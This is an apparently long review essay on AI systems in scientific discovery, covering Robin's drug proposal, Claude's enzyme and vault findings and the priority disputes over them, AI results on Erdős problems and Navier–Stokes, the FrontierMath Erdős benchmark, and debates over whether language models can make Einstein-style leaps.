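5. Robin used the first results to draw up a second list of drugs. It included ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. In the researchers' test, ripasudil increased phagocytosis more than Y-27632 had.

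In Swanson's terms, the researchers gave Robin only C, the disease, and Robin found a B (phagocytosis) and an A (ripasudil). Its task was more open than that of Google's system, which was given a question describing the odd behaviour it had to explain. Robin also changed its proposals in response to new data.

The claim that the idea was new is more doubtful. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before. But other researchers had already connected ROCK inhibitors with macular degeneration. In *Cell Reports* in 2015, Zandi and colleagues reported that a ROCK inhibitor reduced abnormal blood vessel growth in mouse eyes. Cell biologists had also used Y-27632 to help this type of retinal cell grow in the laboratory.

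A defender of Robin can fairly answer that abnormal blood vessels are a feature of the wet form of the disease, and that Zandi's group was studying immune cells, not phagocytosis. Using ripasudil to increase phagocytosis in the dry form seems to have been a new idea in 2025, although using a ROCK inhibitor for macular degeneration was not. Almost any proposal is new if it is described narrowly enough, so a novelty claim means little without an explanation of how far the proposal goes beyond the nearest earlier work. Here the step looks small but useful, because a drug that doctors already prescribe is easier to test in patients than a laboratory chemical.

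The 2025 result came from cells in a dish that engulfed more debris for a few days, which doesn't show that a patient would keep her sight. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns against treating a hypothesis that is ready for experiments as a broader scientific discovery. Swanson's fish oil got further, reaching a small trial in patients.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic set up a biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

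In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search for new enzyme systems with software that finds relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen beforehand. The researchers point out that such software misses any oddity outside those features. A human expert might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could find such oddities at that scale.

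They asked Claude to find "interesting new examples" of the enzyme in a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that about 950 agents worked on this for 21 hours and processed roughly 210 million tokens. They found over 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases and narrowed these to about 3,500, then to the 20 most promising.

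One agent came across a long series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene in a jumbo phage (a phage with a very large genome). The phage also had a gene for a second protein of unknown function. The agent investigated further and wrote a report for the scientists. Yoon and colleagues named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

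Nobody knows what ART does, but the repeats are the basis for comparing it with CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In data from phages infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats are highly active and produce separate pieces of RNA, which suggests to Yoon and colleagues that the RNAs direct the enzyme in some way. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

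Part of the system was already in the literature. Diario TI notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the reverse transcriptase in a *Staphylococcus* phage called MarsHill and a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed the repeats and the additional protein as new, and Claude appeared to be the first to recognise them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei also mentioned a team at Stanford that had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

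Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments and had a good idea of where to look. Yoon and colleagues explain in their introduction that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and with RNAs from the same stretch of DNA. ART has the same three kinds of part. So biologists had already found such combinations in the family the agents were searching, although nobody told the agents to look for an array of repeats.

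### The claim from Copenhagen

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The New York Times broke the story, and The Irish Times also ran it as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group did this using the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself.

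Mestre had also been using Claude for about three years. He uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes, and extensions gave Claude access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. He told the Turkish news agency AA that his group calls the system "jumbotrons", and that the overlap includes not only similar protein families but also the same genes in the same viruses (Sabah, *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası*, 2026).

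He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through training, or people may have steered the search much more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible. In his view, Claude had a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared.

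Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. The other two address the suspicion of a leak, but outsiders can't check them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concluded in October that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

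The match itself is weak evidence of a leak. Both groups used public genomes and the same public experiment, and a 2021 paper had already pointed to the right region of one phage. If two groups find the same real system in the same data, they will report the same genes in the same viruses.

Yoon and colleagues report that the agent's session records show it reading the DNA directly and remarking on the repeats. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably saw the repeats in the data and didn't just recall them, but something learned in training could still have made this candidate look more interesting than the thousands of others.

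### The vaults

In November 2026, Anthropic published a second result, again as a preprint without peer review. It concerned vaults, hollow protein shells that animal and plant cells contain by the thousand. Nobody knows what vaults are for. Claude searched a database of 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and some phages. It then helped choose 44 genes to test in the laboratory. The researchers were able to purify protein from 15 of them, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

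Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas found the search result unsurprising, because other scientists had already seen similar sequences in simple organisms. He thought the real advance was the experimental proof that the particles form. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University said the work relied on conventional experiments at least as much as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

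Anthropic says Claude helped cut the time for purifying vaults from three days to 90 minutes and built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours, a job that usually takes weeks. Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026).

Mestre objected again, saying that alongside his dissertation he had been writing software, with Claude's help, to model how similar proteins assemble into vaults in bacteria and phages. He found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced the project. A second overlap with the same researcher is more striking than one alone, but it is less surprising than it would be if he worked in another field. He studies unusual protein systems in bacteria and phages, and Anthropic's group set out to look for such systems.

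### What the systems did when people asked

In each case, people had already chosen a promising place to look. Penadés asked the narrowest question, and he knew it had an answer. Robin started with the name of a disease. Claude started with a type of enzyme and an instruction to find something interesting, which came closest of the three to noticing something unprompted. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that asking Claude to judge what was interesting was "a real shift" from the usual request to analyse a dataset. He added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

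Google's system and Robin each combined published findings into a specific hypothesis that experiments supported. The tail hypothesis is better evidence of reasoning because Google's system arrived at a mechanism that specialists had overlooked despite having the same facts. Robin's proposal was closer to earlier work but required a longer chain of choices. Neither meets Patel's demand for a discovery that came from a connection a model found by itself.

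Claude's finding tests a somewhat different ability. The repeats, the enzyme gene and the partner gene lie next to one another in the same DNA, so the agent had to notice that something was odd before it had anything to connect. It then connected the pattern with another laboratory's measurements of phage infection. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is good at searching large amounts of material for something rare and less good at imaginative breakthroughs. He also notes that four of the six people who wrote the ART preprint are senior molecular biologists. Peter Yoon, its lead author, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

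### Why credit is hard to assign

Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, but that rule can't settle who contributed what within a project. If an expert picks the enzyme family, an agent finds the repeats and a technician shows that they produce RNA, all three were necessary, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Companies also have a reason to emphasise the agent's part. Shares in gene-editing companies fell after Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had shown that ART edits genes.

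The rule also doesn't cover unpublished work, and this matters much more when scientists discuss that work with an AI system every day. People were impressed by the match with an unpublished result in Penadés's case because Google's system apparently had no way of seeing it. Mestre had typed his unpublished result into Claude, which made people suspicious of the match. Both are matches with unpublished results, so what we can learn about the AI from them depends almost entirely on what it had seen.

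Who was first and whether the model reasoned independently are therefore separate questions. If dated drafts proved that Mestre's group described the system before Claude did, his group would have priority. But if Claude never saw the drafts, its finding would be as good a sign of ability as the hypothesis about tails. If it did learn from them, the finding would mainly show that it can recognise in a database something it has read about.

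An independent auditor could search Mythos 5's training data for Mestre's drafts. Anthropic could also publish the records of all 950 sessions, which would help show how much the scientists steered the search. Repeating the search with an older Claude model that finished training before Mestre uploaded anything would be less useful, because that model would be so much weaker than Mythos 5 that its failure would prove little.

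Arranging a clean test beforehand would be easier. Several laboratories could each give an unpublished result to a third party, keep it away from every AI system, and ask several models the question it answers before publishing. Penadés did nearly this with one result. With 50 results from different fields, and answers scored by people who hadn't written the questions, researchers could estimate how often the models are right.

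## Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem in mathematics comes close to such a test. Nobody has published an answer that the model could have read in training, and mathematicians can check a proposed answer without a laboratory. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the open problem, and to judge whether the answer matters. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Somebody has to search the literature to find out, and a well-known early claim was wrong because nobody had searched thoroughly.

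### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, often with prize money attached. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to catalogue them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

Bloom objected. His site marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

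Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and it can be hard when the paper uses different terms from the question. But the facts were already joined in that paper, whereas Swanson joined the facts about fish oil himself.

### Points one unit apart

The first AI result that many mathematicians found exciting came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture is about the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat plane. For four points, the maximum is five pairs, which two equilateral triangles sharing a side achieve. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. More exactly, for any ε > 0, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

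Erdős had a good arrangement in mind, a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each point well inside the grid has only four others at distance 1, but it has 32 at distance √1105, because a² + b² = 1105 has 32 integer solutions. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √1105, those 32 points are at distance 1 instead.

The number 1105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes splits into two factors if we allow the imaginary unit i. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each has four rotations, for a total of 32. More primes give more partners, but each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow very fast. The number of partners therefore grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

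The disproof keeps this idea and moves it to much larger number systems. Here is a simplified version, whose details may differ from those of the 18-page original:

1. Take a number system with 2d dimensions. The numbers a + bi are the case d = 1. In a larger system, each number has d positions in the plane, because its symbols can be read in several ways (√2, for instance, as the positive or the negative root).
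2. Choose the system so that one fixed prime p splits into d pairs of factors. Take p to the power m, and divide the m copies between the two members of each pair. Each pair allows m + 1 ways of doing this, so there are (m + 1)^d combinations from a single prime.
3. These combinations don't all correspond to actual numbers in the system. They fall into at most (2H)^d classes, where H depends on the family of number systems. Dividing one combination by another in the same class gives a number u whose length is exactly 1 in all d positions. The largest class therefore supplies at least ((m + 1)/2H)^d such numbers.
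4. Collect the numbers whose d positions all lie inside d suitably placed discs of radius 2, allowing the denominators that the u's need. Call the size of this collection n. It is at most B^d, where B depends on p and m but not on d. At least one number in every 4^d stays in the collection whichever u is added to it.
5. Plot just one of the d positions of each number. The points for x and x + u are one unit apart, so a point has on average at least ((m + 1)/8H)^d partners. With m = 16H, this is more than 2^d.

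n is at most B^d, so 2^d is at least n^δ, where δ = log 2/log B. The arrangement therefore has at least ½n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, which contradicts the conjecture because δ does not depend on d.

The argument fails if H grows with d, as it does in many familiar families of number systems. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that certain towers of number systems, each built on the one below, never end. They were answering a question in algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics, that had nothing to do with points on a sheet. The systems in such a tower can have as many dimensions as one likes while H stays fixed, and later refinements allow a chosen prime to split completely at every level.

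Unlike the question about Russ's spouse, the unit distance problem contains no hint of the link. It is stated only in terms of points and distances, so whoever solves it has to work out that infinite towers of number systems are relevant.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who praised it, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques had solved other important problems within days.

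Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. We can't infer from them how often a model succeeds, because OpenAI chose which results to announce.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, built a benchmark to measure this. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered significant and difficult from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre.

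Each model gets one attempt at each problem. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). To succeed, it has to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passes an independent checker, within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five:

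| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Less than $6,000 of this went on successful attempts, and the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Astra could solve a few problems cheaply and repeatedly, but a bigger budget didn't help with most of the others.

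The benchmark probably underestimates what the models can do, because they have to both find a proof and translate it into Lean. The 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relies on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. A model that found the same argument during the test would almost certainly have run out of money before finishing the translation.

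Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that earlier demonstrations do not amount to a systematic study. But their own figure quickly became outdated. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. OpenAI's solutions can't be compared directly with Astra's score because OpenAI used an unreleased model and did not work under the benchmark's limits.

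### A fluid that breaks down

The most famous claim for that unreleased model concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" had proved that such a flow can break down.

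For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, pushed by an outside force f, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side contains the three things that accelerate it: differences in pressure, friction within the fluid, and the outside force. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

One way to look for a breakdown is to begin with a flow that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the force needed to produce it:

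f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u.

This usually fails because the force becomes infinite too. A solution that qualifies for the prize needs a force that stays smooth, so the terms that become infinite must cancel one another. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes OpenAI's flow as a vortex that spirals towards a central point. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI, the large terms cancel exactly.

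This would confirm statements C and D in the Clay Institute's formulation, which allow an outside force. A proof of either would meet the official terms but leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, which many people would consider the more natural question.

Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not the model, had developed the approach. Two other mathematicians accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. About 10,000 copies of the model searched at once for 88 hours, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* says they exchanged 2.7 million messages. Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

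Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

So the evidence for the theorem is good, but the evidence for the human-readable proof is weaker. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof in the week of the announcement, and its rules require a two-year wait after publication. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

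### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one problem in eleven. That is only a rough guide to the success rate, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and a family can contain a partial result.

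The 722 AI-written math papers released by OpenAI include claimed solutions to some of the best-known open questions in their fields. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

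About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on human readers to check them. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

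Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it counts only the errors people have found and is weak evidence of how many remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean.

Independent confirmation of the rest has been slow, partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that citations of other authors had improved in the papers he looked at. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed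 the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed them.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published the model's work on two of them, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third is a claim that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so outsiders have no reason yet to count it as a success.

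### Are these only searches over known techniques?

Some mathematicians think the AI results come from patiently combining existing ideas. In August, OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One concerned soficity, the question of whether finite permutations can approximate every infinite group. Scientific American reports that the key step by the model, Astra, combined ideas from two papers from 2016 and 2019, and concludes that the model showed superhuman patience but made no profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

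A lot of admired human mathematics also joins known results. Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a very strange curve, and Ken Ribet proved that such a curve would violate a conjecture from another part of number theory. Andrew Wiles then proved enough of that conjecture to settle the theorem. If Frey showed insight by connecting the theorem to curves that other people had defined, then the fact that a model joined known results can't show that it lacks insight.

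But Wiles also had to develop new methods, and some mathematicians are remembered mainly for concepts that changed which questions their colleagues asked. There is much less evidence of either in the AI results. The unit distance disproof may be the best candidate, since others could use its techniques elsewhere. Its main ingredients, however, were decades old.

Astra's results don't fit another meaning of "search", which is blind trial and error with a reliable checker at the end. It disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, and there are far too many possible proofs for a random search to succeed so regularly. The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort also had to choose which ideas to pursue, although that effort looks more like brute force, with 10,000 agents and billions of words of output.

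These results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models can't join facts nobody has joined for them. They provide much less evidence about how well models judge when information is missing, because a mathematical problem fully defines the right answer and a proof removes doubt about it.

Some results in the October release may bear on whether an AI system can notice a connection that nobody asked about. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions it answered, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. If so, the model chose what to investigate, whereas Penadés and Bloom made that choice for the systems they tested. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, and it has not published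 the prompts.

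## Einstein's leap: forming an explanation from few observations

A physicist may have to invent the axioms that a mathematician working on an open problem already has, and some researchers think language models can't invent them. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view. Zahavy worked on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, so he accepts that machines can deduce.

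He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a physicist makes an intuitive jump from sense experience to a set of axioms, then deduces consequences from the axioms and checks them against experience.

Zahavy classes this jump as abduction, which the philosopher Charles Peirce described as going from a rule and a result back to a case. For the dark bakery, the rule is that a burst pipe closes the shop, the result is the dark window, and the case is that a pipe has burst. Zahavy's argument that models have no mechanism for this has four premises:

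1. Induction could not have led Einstein to general relativity, because Newton's theory already predicted almost every observation.
2. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms, because deduction starts from them.
3. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and he managed it by imagining a physical experience, that of a person in free fall.
4. A language model has only text and no sensations to draw on, so it can't do the same.

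### What Einstein had to go on

In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. This became the equivalence principle, which states that within a small region the effects of gravity and of acceleration are the same. In 1912 he began working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and within a year they had almost the right equations. They threw them out because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law in weak fields. Einstein needed two more years to find the mistake. The equations he presented in November 1915 are

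R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik,

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes the matter and energy in it.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive these equations from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915, and could find errors like the one from 1913. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a model could make the leap Einstein made in 1907.

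His premise about scarce data is largely right. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan.

But the theories of the time contradicted each other. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, lets nothing travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts this and thinks an AI could find such a conflict by searching the literature for inconsistencies, but he argues that finding an error is different from finding the fix. That's fair, but the contradiction still gave Einstein an error signal that the measurements did not.

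The premise about physical experience is weaker. Suppose a body has inertial mass m_i, which resists acceleration, and gravitational mass m_g, which determines its weight. For an observer falling with acceleration g, the body's own acceleration x″ satisfies

m_i x″ = m_g g − m_i g = (m_g − m_i)g.

If the two masses are equal, the right side is zero for every body, and whatever the observer lets go of floats beside him. This calculation doesn't require the sensation of falling. Einstein then applied the principle to all of physics, including light, which the calculation doesn't justify. From that he predicted that gravity bends light and slows clocks, which nobody had observed. This was a leap, but he could have started it from a line of algebra. The evidence that he needed sensation is his own account of how he thought, and one physicist's account isn't enough to rule out other ways of reaching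 the idea.

The argument also depends on two meanings of "abduction", which Zahavy defines as inferring a case "or a new Rule". A customer who guesses that a pipe has burst picks one of several familiar causes, while Einstein came up with a new law. Zahavy says models can't do abduction in general, but his evidence is about inventing laws, which very few people have done. He also says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with hidden rules, requires an abductive leap, so by his own account a model that solves those puzzles has made one. That leaves the narrower claim that models can't invent physical laws by imagining physical experience.

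### Does compression rule out the leap?

Zahavy's main target is a theory of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sees discovery as compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. A standard way to write this is to choose the theory T that minimises

L(T) + L(D | T),

where L(T) is the number of bits needed to state the theory and L(D | T) is the number needed to record whatever it fails to predict in the data D. Newton's theory left almost nothing unpredicted, so the second term was already tiny. In Zahavy's view, a compressing machine would have kept Newton and added Vulcan, which costs only a few numbers, and would never have considered curved space.

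This conclusion seems premature. The data included light and electromagnetism as well as planets, and a theory that covers everything can't contain two parts that contradict each other. Adding exceptions to resolve the contradiction increases L(T). Decades of failed searches also counted against Vulcan.

Consistency alone would not have led to general relativity, though. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall alike, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn in the wrong direction. A few observations can be enough to choose an explanation when few candidates are left, and here a single measurement, the 43 arcseconds, could decide between two consistent theories.

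Compression can therefore explain why general relativity beats its rivals once somebody has written them all down. Zahavy is right that it doesn't explain where the candidates come from. Einstein's 1913 theory had ten complicated equations, and a search that accepts only improvements would have rejected it. But a search can also propose many complete theories and score each one at the end, so the steps in between don't have to be improvements.

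A bigger gap in the argument is that a language model compresses human writing, not measurements of planets. That writing contains millions of examples of people forming explanations, in doctors' notes, detective stories and physicists' letters. A network that has learned something about diagnosing can more easily predict the next line of a diagnosis. The shortage of data in 1907 is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn to form hypotheses. We would need experiments to find out whether it can learn to do this as well as Einstein, and Zahavy's position paper contains none.

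### Training a model on the past

One possible experiment is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could discover general relativity (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

The cutoff year matters because Einstein's review, which contains the equivalence principle, was in print well before 1911. A model trained on physics journals up to that year could read about the leap that Zahavy thinks models can't make, and would only have to do the part he thinks they can. To test the leap itself, the training text should end after special relativity appeared in 1905 and before the review came out. It should also include German, the language Einstein published in, but the historical models described below learned mainly from English.

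Levine and colleagues built talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have tried a more modest test, in which they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The models got some right, but only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions, which may be right, but a single changed character is weak evidence.

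Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closer to testing physics. It has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla further trained with rewards to explain observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

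The score is hard to interpret. Each question includes the puzzling observation, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity needed a new theory. The model had also been trained to explain contradictions of this kind, and its training data may have included one of the answers. Max Planck published his explanation of blackbody radiation in 1900, and according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics models were built on a version trained on physics texts up to 1905.

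Hla has since trained versions that more carefully exclude later text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900 and describes a replacement that wasn't. *GPT-1905* describes a related model whose training text ends just before special relativity and includes Planck's early work but not the photon.

All these models are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built another, TypewriterLM, and compared it with its rivals. They used multiple-choice questions from school science and a list of historical events, for which the table counts an answer as correct even if the model got the year wrong:

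| Model | Weights | Text ends | Harder science questions | Recalls events before the cut-off | Recalls events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. A model that barely beats guessing at school science shouldn't be expected to reinvent a theory of gravity, so its failure to do so would be almost no evidence for or against Zahavy's claim.

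Better models will be hard to build because old text is limited and the scans are poor. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Physics text is also scarce, and the journals of the Royal Society make up just 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far less capable than today's leading systems, so for now only a success would be informative.

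### Leaks from the future

A success would be informative only if the model had been trained on nothing written after the discovery. An early version of talkie, which was supposed to have no knowledge of anything after 1930, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The current version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it described a second world war as unlikely. Leaked knowledge can evidently remain in a model without affecting most of its answers, which makes the leak hard to detect by asking the model questions.

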